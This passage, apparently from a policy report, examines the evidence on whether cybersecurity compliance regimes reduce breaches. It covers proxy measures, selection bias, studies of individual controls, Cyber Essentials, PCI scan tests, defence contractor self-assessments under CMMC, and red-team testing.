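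A Bureau of Cyber Statistics would come closest to what researchers need. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to devise a national cyber strategy, proposed the bureau in 2020, modelled on the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It would collect incident reports, fine organisations that failed to report, and publish anonymised figures. The bureau is still only a proposal, and the share of the commission's original recommendations in full effect fell from 48 to 35 per cent in a year, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025).

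The commission first wanted the bureau in the Commerce Department, but its later draft put the bureau inside CISA, where it could use CIRCIA reports. CISA would then also produce the figures Congress uses to judge CISA's own directives, so the bureau would need real independence from the rest of the agency.

The Cyber Safety Review Board studied a few incidents in depth instead of counting many. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it was modeled loosely on the board that investigates air crashes. It had no power to compel evidence, but it published its findings. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The loss matters because the board produced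 the kind of public account that breached companies' lawyers now try to avoid.

Insurers have one advantage over all of these bodies, since they hold records on customers that made no claim as well as on those that did. They know less about causes. Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers almost never receive investigators' written findings, and that some lawyers would not even let them photograph presentation slides. One underwriter had rewritten an insurer's approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020, but admitted that the changes came from personal understanding and "not from real data". Another insurer had drafted a policy that would make customers hand over investigators' reports, though it was not yet pushing customers to accept it. (The next section covers what insurers' data show about particular controls.)

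### Measures that stand in for breaches

Until better counts exist, regulators can measure conditions that should make breaches less likely. Three are common.

| Measure | When a better figure suggests fewer breaches | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exposed flaws | Attackers use those flaws, and scans reach every system | Scans miss computers, or intruders log in with stolen passwords |
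| Time to patch | Updates arrive before attackers do | Attackers strike within days, or the average leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Time to detect an intruder | Staff find intruders before they do harm | The average leaves out intruders whom nobody has found |

Detection time is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose ten intruders break into a group of firms. The firms find five of them after 10 days each and never find the others, so the average time to detection is 10 days. The firms then improve their monitoring and also find three of the remaining intruders, each after 200 days. The average rises to about 81 days, although the firms are now better at finding intruders. The average can also fall when defenders have not improved, because ransomware gangs announce themselves to demand payment, so a rise in ransomware can make detection look faster.

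Patching time has a clearer link to breaches, but only to those that begin with an unpatched flaw. Suppose these make up a fifth of all breaches, and faster patching prevents half of them. If the attackers do not switch to another method, total breaches fall by 10 per cent, from 2 to 1.8 per cent of firms a year. A trial would need about 73,000 firms in each group to detect that difference. A regulator can tell from patching times within weeks whether firms are obeying an order, but not whether attackers have started stealing more passwords instead.

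Evidence linking such a measure to intrusions would support it best, and CISA could soon collect some from the forensic checks its latest directive requires. If CISA compared the results with the number of days each system had been exposed, it could estimate how much risk each day of delay adds.

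## Whether compliant organisations are breached less often

Even with a full record of breaches, a regulator would find it hard to tell whether certification works, because firms that seek a certificate may differ from firms that don't. Suppose a country has 1,000 firms. Half are careful and have a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, and half are careless and have a 6 per cent chance. The certificate does nothing for security, but 80 per cent of careful firms get one and only 20 per cent of careless firms do. On average, certified firms would then have a 2.8 per cent chance of a breach each year, compared with 5.2 per cent for uncertified firms.

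| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 2.8% |
| Not certified | 100 | 400 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 5.2% |

Certified firms have a 46 per cent lower breach rate, but this could be true even if certification did nothing to prevent breaches, because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Studies of single controls have the same problem, since careful firms are also more likely to install them.

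### Which controls go with fewer incidents

Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, looked for studies that linked controls at real organisations to outcomes such as insurance claims, ransomware and infected computers. They found 18, seven of them academic and 11 from insurers, brokers and technology companies. The studies measured different things, so Woods and Seymour mostly compared how controls ranked within each study rather than effect sizes.

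Reducing what outsiders can reach came first, and fast patching came second. Firms reduce what outsiders can reach through hardening, which means closing unused network ports, switching off services they don't need and configuring machines securely. The clearest figures on hardening are from Marsh, an insurance broker that compared clients' questionnaire answers with their later claims. Marsh tested 11 controls, and the table shows the six for which Woods and Seymour give a ratio.

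| Control | Likelihood of a claim without it, relative to with it | Equivalent reduction in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Managing administrators' access | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 | 31% |

Marsh did not adjust for other differences between its clients. In the example above, uncertified firms were 1.86 times as likely to suffer a breach as certified ones, so the worthless certificate would have placed above training, email filtering and multi-factor login in Marsh's ranking. Selection is less likely to explain the result for hardening, because the effect would have to be much stronger to produce a ratio of 5.58.

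There are signs of selection in the data. In another of the studies, 69 per cent of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multi-factor login does not help a company restore its files, so the companies that had it were probably better prepared in other ways.

The evidence on patching comes from more sources. Two studies that compared security scans with insurance claims ranked patching speed as the second-best predictor of claims. In one of them, the best predictor was the scanning company's overall score, which included patching. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with at least one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 per cent more likely to claim. Those running software that its manufacturer no longer supported were about 3.7 times as likely to claim.

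Multi-factor login produced the most puzzling results. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of an account being taken over by 99 per cent, and Google found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94 per cent of phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones. Yet it came last of the 11 controls in Marsh's comparison. Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers, or that companies roll it out unevenly. Uneven rollout matters because an attacker may need only one unprotected account.

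Insurers also found differences between products. At-Bay reported a claims rate of 0.19 per cent for firms that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers, 0.14 per cent for users of Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 per cent for users of Google's. Coalition found that firms with exposed Fortinet remote-access devices were three times as likely to make a claim. These comparisons cannot show whether the products with more claims were less secure or whether less careful firms tended to choose them.

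Size can also distort the results. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. Similarly, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best predictor of claims.

Hardening and patching may also have ranked highly because they are easy to study. A researcher can see open ports and old software from outside a company's network, but needs the company's help to learn whether it reviews its logs. Woods and Seymour call this the searchlight effect and warn against assuming that a control doesn't work just because there is little evidence about it.

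Another attempt to rank controls by evidence produced a different list. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, sought a short standard for local governments. The centre rejected many sources because they did not document their methods, and based its list on the remaining three. Three of its 12 safeguards concern multi-factor login, but none requires prompt patching of ordinary software. Secure configuration is on both lists, which strengthens the case for it.

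Practitioners' opinions do not resolve the disagreement. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 practitioners about 20 well-known controls. Most of those with an opinion rated every control effective, but they did not agree on which was best. Each practitioner could pick up to three, and the two most popular choices, vulnerability assessment and control of administrators' privileges, got only seven votes each.

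Woods and Seymour conclude that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because how well a firm runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. Their evidence does not establish this, because they selected studies that linked controls to incidents, not studies that compared firms with and without a legal duty. A law can also regulate how well a firm runs a control, for example by setting a deadline for patching.

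They favour public information instead, and credit the KEV catalog with helping to make patching effective. But the catalog cannot explain the result of one of the two patching comparisons, because CISA launched it in November 2021 and the data in that comparison end in June 2021.

None of the industry studies went through academic peer review, and some of the companies were testing their own products. The review's two authors have both worked for Coalition, though the paper's disclosure statement reports no conflict of interest. They argue that commercial bias would more likely have favoured products than patching and configuration, which a firm's own staff can do using free advice. This is a fair point about security products, but companies that sell security scans benefit from evidence that scan results predict claims.

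### Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is the best place to look for an effect of certification, because it has run since 2014 and has few requirements. It covers five kinds of control:

- firewalls that let in only necessary traffic from the internet
- secure configuration of computers and network devices
- user accounts with only the access that each person needs
- protection against malware
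- prompt security updates.

These include the two that Woods and Seymour ranked highest. Their review includes a study of Israeli firms that tested a similar package of six easy controls. It found that 42 per cent of firms with the controls reported an attack in the past year, against 80 per cent of firms without them. The rate was 47.5 per cent lower for firms with the controls, about the same difference as the worthless certificate produced in the example.

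Researchers have also assessed on paper how well the five controls mitigate vulnerabilities. According to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, Such and colleagues examined 200 vulnerabilities in 2015 and found that the controls mitigated 99 per cent of them. In a second test in 2019, the controls fully mitigated 69 per cent of the 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of the companies considered, and partly mitigated another 29 per cent.

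Neither result means that the scheme stops 99 per cent of attacks. Woods and Seymour point out that the 2019 test used hypothetical company networks and assumed that firms installed updates on time, which many do not. The test also used randomly chosen vulnerabilities, whereas attackers use only about 5 per cent of all vulnerabilities. At that rate, attackers would use about seven of the 137 tested, and all seven could be among the 40 or so that the controls only partly mitigated.

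Insurance claims are closer to a real outcome. The NCSC reported that organisations with the Cyber Essentials certificate made 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. According to the UK government's *cyber essentials 10 years on*, the minister Feryal Clark put the figure at 92 per cent in October 2024 and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security. A 2026 government press release gave the same figure for "last year" and again presented it as proof. Either the figure had not changed or officials reused the old one.

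A selection effect as strong as the one in the example could not explain the whole gap. An 80 per cent gap means that uncertified firms claim at five times the rate of certified ones. In the example, careless firms are only three times as likely as careful ones to be breached, so the gap would be at most 67 per cent, even if every careful firm and no careless firm had a certificate. For selection alone to explain an 80 per cent gap, some uncertified firms would have to be at least five times as risky as the safest certified ones. For the 92 per cent figure, they would have to be more than 12 times as risky.

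If selection were as strong as in the example, the certificate would have to cut a firm's risk by 63 per cent to produce the 80 per cent gap, and by 85 per cent to produce the 92 per cent gap. Those would be impressive reductions, but nobody has measured how strong the selection is. The summary of Pye Tait's evaluation doesn't give the number of claims, and if certified firms made only a handful, much of the difference could be luck. Firm size might make the scheme look less effective than it is, because larger firms tend to claim more and are more likely to be certified. In the UK, 31 per cent of large businesses hold the certificate, compared with 0.2 per cent of those with fewer than ten staff.

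Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It did not compare how often attacks succeeded in the two groups, because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. The survey therefore mainly measured opinions. Of the holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls had improved their protection.

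The survey also suggests that certified firms would have been more careful anyway. Holders were asked how fully they would have adopted each of the five kinds of control without the scheme, and their average scores ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Pye Tait suggests that they may already have been security-conscious or may have overestimated themselves. Holders were also more than twice as likely to use ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security (26 per cent against 11 per cent).

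However, 35 per cent of holders said they first got the certificate mainly because government contracts required it. These firms did not apply out of caution, so insurers could learn more by comparing the firms' claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that did not bid for those contracts.

Some organisations also made changes because of the scheme. One large company told interviewers that it had noticed 500 or 600 machines near the end of their supported life because of Cyber Essentials. Of 53 surveyed organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five kinds of control, so holding the more elaborate ISO 27001 certificate does not guarantee that an organisation has the basic controls in place.

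Clark also said organisations that required their suppliers to be certified had fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the survey, only 8 per cent of holders had noticed a fall in incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57 per cent found it too hard to judge. The government may have had other evidence, but its own evaluation gives the claim little support.

The scheme could also work well and still do little for the country as a whole, because few organisations are certified. The Record noted that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations were certified in February 2024. According to the UK government, certification bodies issued 38,591 basic certificates in the year to June 2025, still equivalent to less than 1 per cent of eligible organisations. But in a 2023 government survey, 20 per cent of businesses said they had controls in all five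 areas. Many uncertified firms therefore have the controls too, so comparing them with certified firms tests the certificate more than the controls.

### What a fully compliant organisation can still lack

A certificate's value also depends on the quality of the standard behind it. Stevens and colleagues audited three US standards line by line and found 148 weaknesses. They rated each one by how often it was likely to cause trouble and how much damage it could do.

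| Standard | Controls | Weaknesses | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-data rules | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electric grid standard | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Stevens and colleagues judged the grid standard the strongest, but it and the tax-data rules each had about one weakness for every four controls, compared with one for every 18 in PCI DSS. The most serious problem in the grid standard was that it did not require operators to test updates before installing them on systems that supply power. The tax-data rules let technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker had tampered with it.

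The experts confirmed 18 of the 20 weaknesses they reviewed in PCI DSS and 17 of 20 in the tax-data rules, but only one of nine in the grid standard. The expert on the grid standard, who had helped write the wider set of rules, called most of the other weaknesses plausible but said that related standards covered some of the risk.

The researchers then found that nobody had a procedure for receiving reports of flaws in a standard. They tried to reach the tax authority nine times over three months and got only automatic replies. The organisations that register software flaws refused to list these weaknesses because the flaws were in documents, not programs. The PCI Security Standards Council responded best, as it promised the wider scope for version 4 and considered clarifying some vague requirements. The grid expert promised to raise the findings with the standard's working groups, but the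 next revision was years away.

Almost half of the weaknesses in the tax-data rules were in a section copied from an old version of NIST's catalogue of controls, which NIST had since updated twice. Standards that copy text this way can keep mistakes that have been fixed in the original.

The researchers did not count breaches, so the audit cannot show how much these gaps matter in practice.

### Hospitals and compulsory security

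American hospitals are useful for studying compulsory security because federal law has long required them to protect patient data and report large breaches. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) covers more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It distinguishes substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, from symbolic adopters, which install it mainly to look responsible. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and it was less effective at symbolic adopters.

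This supports the complaint about box-ticking, but the researchers used a model to infer which hospitals were symbolic adopters from breach patterns and from characteristics such as size, age and ownership. They did not observe staff using the technology. A small hospital may have struggled because it had few security staff, not because it wanted only to look secure.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that investments made before a breach were associated with fewer later failures than investments made after one. The benefit was greater when organisations invested voluntarily than when a rule required them to. Selection could explain part of this, since organisations that invest voluntarily are probably better run.

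A mandate can still be useful if it reduces each organisation's risk by less than voluntary investment does, because it reaches more organisations. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 5 per cent yearly risk of a breach. If 200 invest voluntarily and cut their risk by 30 per cent, they prevent three breaches a year. If a law makes the other 800 invest and they cut their risk by only 10 per cent, they prevent four.

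Kwon and Johnson's *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018) has the strongest design. It examines hospitals that attested, in return for payments, to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, which included a security risk analysis. It matches these hospitals with similar ones that had not attested and compares how breaches changed in each group. This removes the effect of differences that stay constant over time, such as a hospital always having been careful.

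Breaches by outsiders fell soon after attestation but did not fall further in the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later, and attestation was not linked to deliberate misuse by insiders. The early rise may have occurred because staff were still learning a new records system or because detection improved. Because attestation covered the use of electronic records as well as security, the study cannot separate the effect of the security requirement from that of the other requirements.

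The evidence is strongest for single controls, particularly hardening and fast patching, where several imperfect datasets agree and the effect has a clear technical explanation. For certificates, the Cyber Essentials claims figures are promising, but they need counts and a comparison that accounts for selection. The effect of legal mandates on breaches is the least certain of the three. The hospital studies suggest that it varies with the kind of breach and with how seriously an organisation takes the work, and Thaw's comparison of regulated and unregulated industries is too weak to show whether mandates reduce breaches.

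## Whether assessments detect false compliance

Comparisons of certified and uncertified firms count every certified firm as having the controls it claims. If some don't, the controls will look less useful than they are. Suppose the controls cut a firm's yearly risk of a breach from 4 to 2 per cent, but a third of certified firms don't have them. Certified firms would then have an average risk of about 2.7 per cent, and the comparison would show a fall of a third instead of a half.

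To measure how often certificates are false, someone has to check the same system twice. Researchers can give an assessor a system whose flaws they already know, and governments can inspect firms that have assessed themselves.

### A test shop with planted flaws

Most online shops covered by PCI DSS assess themselves, and the quarterly scan of their site is the only outside check. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) tested how well the scans work.

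Researchers built an online shop from widely used e-commerce software, planted 35 flaws in it and ordered security scans as any customer would. A scanner could in principle find 29 of the flaws from outside, and a shop had to fix 26 of those to pass. The remaining six of the 35 concerned how the shop stored card numbers and passwords, which can't be seen from outside, so a real shop would only have to answer questions about its storage.

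The researchers tested six services, four of them on the PCI Security Standards Council's approved list. Two of the approved services used the same scanning system, so they share a row in the table. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what the service told them to fix, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed.

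| Service | Approved? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Found but left unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Every service passed the shop even though it still let customers send sensitive details over an unencrypted connection. None found either of two flaws in the login pages that could let an attacker send commands to the shop's database.

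Flaws of that second kind are hard to find from outside, even with many requests. Each approved service sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000. Rahaman and colleagues then ran four specialist website scanners on the flaws the services had missed, and only one scanner found one of the two database flaws. Stricter rules for scanning companies would not solve this problem.

All six services detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should have been an automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Only two made the researchers fix it, while the other four reported it as a minor issue and passed the shop. Five of the six services broke the guidelines by letting such flaws through, by the paper's detailed count, but according to its abstract none of the six fully followed them.

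A higher price did not guarantee a better scan. The two services that shared a system charged $2,995 and $495 a year but produced the same results. A shop that wants only a certificate has good reason to choose the cheaper one and little reason to pay $2,190 for Scanner 2, which would give it the most work.

Six services are too few to show whether approved scanners are better than unapproved ones, and the results date from 2019. The researchers withheld the services' names because some of the services' terms forbid customers to publish test results. But they picked services that looked reputable, and the council already makes scanning companies pass a test on a trial system before it approves them. The researchers spent $1,198 on scans, so the council could cheaply repeat the exercise in secret every year.

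### The shops that should have failed

Rahaman and colleagues also scanned 1,203 real websites that take card payments, looking for 17 flaws they could check without disturbing the site. Eighty-six per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them, and 43 per cent had two or more. The tool seems to have been accurate, since a closer check of 100 of the sites found only one false alarm.

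The 86 per cent figure overstates the danger. The most common violation, at 63 per cent of sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from other companies' servers. PCI DSS has since added rules about such scripts, but an attacker must tamper with one before it can steal card details. At most about 28 per cent of sites had a violation that the researchers rated highly severe. For example, 14 per cent did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 9 per cent ran remote-access software with known flaws.

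The researchers also assumed that most of these shops had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm this for each shop. Some shops might never have been scanned, which would be their banks' fault rather than a scanning company's, and others might have changed their sites after their last scan. The survey therefore shows how many shops broke the rules, but the test shop is better evidence that scanners pass sites they should fail.

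The researchers shared their findings with the council, which confirmed that live websites are hard to test because thorough probing can disrupt them.

### What defence contractors reported about themselves

American defence contractors provide a larger test of self-assessment. Since 2017, those that handle controlled unclassified information (government information that is sensitive but not secret) have had to meet a NIST standard with 110 requirements. For eight years the government mostly accepted their claims of compliance without checking them, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), by the think tank CSIS.

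Inspections contradicted contractors' claims of compliance. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined whether contractors had adequate controls. The audit followed 248 cyber incidents that contractors had reported in just over three years, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). The auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine. Inside Defense reported that contractors did not consistently apply requirements such as multi-factor login, and that the military services and defence agencies had no process for checking whether they did.

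The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) reviewed ten research contractors and found violations at all of them. The department had by then told its contracting officers to verify compliance, but the audit noted that the rule covered only new or extended contracts.

Ten failures out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds because few organisations meet every item on a long list, as with PCI DSS. The size of the gap between a contractor's claim and the inspectors' findings is more informative. The National Law Review reported that the Navy contractor LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110. Government assessors gave it minus 170, on a scale that goes down to minus 203, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026).

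LOGZONE was probably an extreme case, since the government is more likely to pursue the worst offenders. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related companies over allegations that included inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). These cases show that a self-assessment can be almost entirely wrong, but not what share of contractors overstate their compliance. Britain's GovAssure reviewers found a milder version of the same problem in government departments.

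### How CMMC was meant to check the claims

The Defense Department created CMMC mainly to verify security requirements that contractors already had. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes its three levels.

- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. The contractor assesses itself every year against 15 requirements.
- **Level 2** covers controlled unclassified information and has 110 requirements. The contractor assesses itself every three years, or hires an accredited outside organisation if the information is defence-related.
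- **Level 3** covers the most critical of this information and adds 24 requirements. Government assessors visit every three years.

Contractors at Levels 2 and 3 must also affirm every year that they still comply. An outside assessor reads policies and technical records, interviews staff and tests selected controls. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation that had been through many government assessments, called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity".

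CMMC has some protection against bad assessors. An assessment organisation must pass a government assessment of its own security and get authorisation from the Cyber AB, a private accreditation body. Assessors need a certificate, and team leaders also need at least five years' cybersecurity experience. The Cyber AB also hears appeals when contractors and assessors disagree. This helps contractors that have failed unfairly, but nobody involved has a reason to appeal against an undeserved pass.

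The larger problem was a shortage of assessors. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors for about 80,000 firms that were expected to need an outside assessment. If each assessment took three assessors one week, those 633 people would need more than seven years to assess every firm once, but certificates expire after three years.

Demand would have built up gradually, though, because outside assessments were due to start appearing widely in new contracts in November 2026 and to reach all covered contracts two years later. The number of assessment organisations had grown to 103 by March 2026, but they had issued only 1,074 Level 2 certificates. GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could grant waivers, but GAO warned that too many would undermine the purpose of checking.

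### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

The Department of Defense suspended the wider rollout of CMMC on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to begin. Officials may now require only self-assessments under CMMC, and must remove demands for outside or Level 3 assessments from contracts they have not yet awarded, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026). Contractors must still meet the 110 security requirements, and the government still inspects some contractors.

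Kirsten Davies, chief information officer of the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department, said that CMMC imposed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially on small businesses, and that there were not enough assessors (War Department, 2026). In September she added that CMMC should rely less on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to three-year certificates and three-year self-assessments.

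The argument about cost depends on what the figures include. The first two figures in the table come from the Pentagon and the last two from the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small companies.

| What a small company pays for at Level 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The outside assessor's fee | $31,000 |
| The whole outside assessment, including preparation and staff time | $102,000 |
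| Compliance with a self-assessment | $388,600 |
| Compliance with an outside assessment | $593,800 |

According to the SBA's figures, a company that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds of the cost. Most of that presumably goes to the security work, which has been compulsory since 2017. CSIS notes that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of the audit with the larger cost of meeting the standard. The suspension saves an honest company about $100,000 to $200,000, but a dishonest company saves much more because it can also skip the security work.

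Legal penalties may not deter a dishonest contractor. LOGZONE settled for $507,144. A company that considered only the money would risk a penalty of that size to avoid $388,600 of work if its chance of being caught were below 77 per cent. Legal fees and lost contracts would add to the loss, but few contractors can expect a government inspection.

Small companies still have good reason to complain. CSIS reports that large contractors have increasingly demanded Level 2 from suppliers whose current work does not involve controlled information, in case they need to share some later. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 (almost $40,000 per employee) for preparation, an assessment and any repairs.

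### What the reform task force proposed

The department set up a task force to review CMMC and asked companies for their views. Five of the task force's seven questions were about cost and administrative burden. It received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the suspension. Many respondents stood to save money, so the responses are better evidence that the assessments were unpopular than that they were ineffective.

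In October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Lyndon Lattie, a witness at the November hearing, said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of controlled information could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Contractors often receive a package in which only a few documents need protection, and they secure every system that handles the package because the government has not marked those documents.

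Better marking would reduce the shortage of assessors without requiring anyone to trust self-assessments, but it might not be enough alone. Even if it halved the number of firms that needed an outside assessment, the 633 assessors in the example would take more than three and a half years to visit them all. Marking also has practical limits. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturing company, told the hearing that engineers cannot always remove the sensitive parts of a drawing and still leave a supplier enough information to do the work.

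Witnesses also asked for help with assessment costs and for shared online systems where small suppliers could use sensitive files without storing them. A Senate bill would provide grants of up to $100,000, but its $50 million budget would cover only 500 grants of that size. The bill stalled in July.

Outside assessments were still suspended at the time of the hearing, but some companies want them anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments. It found that 78.2 per cent of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate, and that only 23.3 per cent of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing their demands on suppliers. Other customers seem to accept self-assessments. Secureframe reports that Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip its risk questionnaire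 if they report a Level 2 assessment, even one they carried out themselves.

The shortage of assessors is a good reason to phase in outside assessments, but it does not make self-assessments more reliable. The government could instead inspect a random sample of contractors. If it visited 400 and found serious false claims at 30 per cent, the true share would probably be within five percentage points of that. Random inspections would show how common serious false claims are and give every contractor some reason to be honest.

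### When the assessed firm chooses and pays

An assessor that depends on its clients for work has a financial reason to be lenient. For example, if it charges $31,000 and a client that fails has a 50 per cent chance of taking its next assessment to a more lenient rival, failing a client costs the assessor an average of $15,500. If it wrongly passes the client instead, there might be a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach and a one-in-ten chance that the assessor has to pay for it. That payment would have to average more than $7.75 million for wrongly passing the client to cost the assessor more than failing it.

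The figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. An assessor loses an unhappy client at once, while a false pass may never be discovered. Even after Target's breach, the banks that sued its alleged assessor dropped their claims within a week. An assessor with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a false pass, but only if customers can tell good assessments from bad ones.

SOC 2 leaves more room for leniency than PCI DSS because a company designs many of its own controls. Many start-ups also buy software that collects their evidence and helps them find an auditor. In March 2026, an anonymous critic alleged that Delve, which sells such software, had supplied near-identical SOC 2 reports with conclusions written before an auditor examined the evidence. Delve denied the allegations and said that independent auditors issued the reports.

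The dispute drew more attention when attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. The company behind LiteLLM had obtained security certificates through Delve. To establish whether the certificates were false, an investigator would have to compare a sample of the reports with the evidence behind them. The attack does not show that the certificates were false, because attackers can also break into a thoroughly audited company. Identical wording in the reports is not proof either, since auditors commonly use templates.

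Customers have little chance of noticing that hundreds of SOC 2 reports use the same text, because a company normally shares its report in confidence and each customer sees only the reports of its own few suppliers. A body that received every report could search for copied conclusions automatically and repeat some of the audits.

### Simulated attacks and machine-collected evidence

Regulators can also ask for evidence that is harder to write in advance. They can order simulated attacks or have software collect evidence directly from a company's systems.

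| Method | Cost | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Moderate; mostly staff time | Every control in scope, usually by sample | A convincing document can describe a control that does not work |
| Simulated attack | High; specialists work for months | A few routes into a few organisations | A failed attack does not show that every route is closed |
| Machine-collected evidence | High to set up, then low | Every connected system, often daily | Software misses unconnected systems and cannot judge people's decisions |

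Since 2014, the Bank of England has run CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms. Specialists study who is likely to attack a particular firm, and testers then imitate those attackers on its live systems. Only a few of the firm's staff know about the exercise. Since January 2025, the European Union has required financial firms that the authorities select to undergo a similar threat-led test, normally at least every three years.

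Regulators' summaries of CBEST results describe repeated weaknesses in basics such as secure configuration, access control and intrusion detection. The firms tested are some of the most closely supervised in the UK, and they have large security budgets and plenty of documents to show an assessor.

CISA's red-team assessments in the United States have produced similar results. In 2022 its team broke into a large infrastructure organisation that had asked for the test and that CISA considered to have mature security. The organisation did not detect the team, even when the team tried to set off alarms. At a federal agency in 2023, CISA's team went undetected for months after entering through an unpatched server. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available update after the team told its contacts there about the flaw.

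A document review could have shown that both organisations had monitoring tools, but not that their staff would fail to notice an intruder. Target had the same problem in 2013. A simulated attack tests the controls and the people together, so it is the best available check on whether staff act on warnings.

Red-team testing is too expensive to use on 80,000 defence contractors. CISA does not charge for its exercises, but its team can visit only a few organisations a year. Under CBEST, the firm being tested hires the testers, which gives them a reason to please it, although the regulator oversees the work and the firm must choose accredited companies. Testers also have to avoid damaging live systems, while real attackers do not. Published results come from organisations that regulators selected or that volunteered, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the weaknesses are elsewhere.

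Evidence takes less work to update when software collects it. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for the US government, has traditionally relied on long security documents that an outside assessor checks. In 2025 it began testing FedRAMP 20x, in which companies show that they meet a shorter set of security indicators, as far as possible using evidence that software collects and keeps up to date. If someone switches off a required login control, this evidence can show the change the next day instead of at the next annual assessment.

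This suits cloud companies, which already control most of their systems through software. A machine shop that works from printed drawings would gain much less. The assessed company usually builds or configures the software that collects the evidence, and could leave systems out by mistake or on purpose. The State Department's iPost scores had this weakness. An independent assessor therefore still has to check what the software covers. The assessor can do this by planting a flaw, as Rahaman and colleagues did, and seeing whether it appears in the evidence.

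## Whether compliance work displaces security work

Even an accurate assessment can do harm if the people preparing for it would otherwise be fixing security problems. FISMA's critics made this complaint, and industry bodies now make it about overlapping rules. The complaint combines three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Compliance takes staff time away from security | Records of how the same staff spent their time before and after a rule, and of the security work they left undone |
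| Compliance steers money to the wrong controls | Spending on each control before and after a rule, and evidence of which controls reduce incidents |
| Firms arrange their systems so that rules do not apply | Changes to systems or asset lists when a rule arrives, or an outsider's count to compare with the firm's own |

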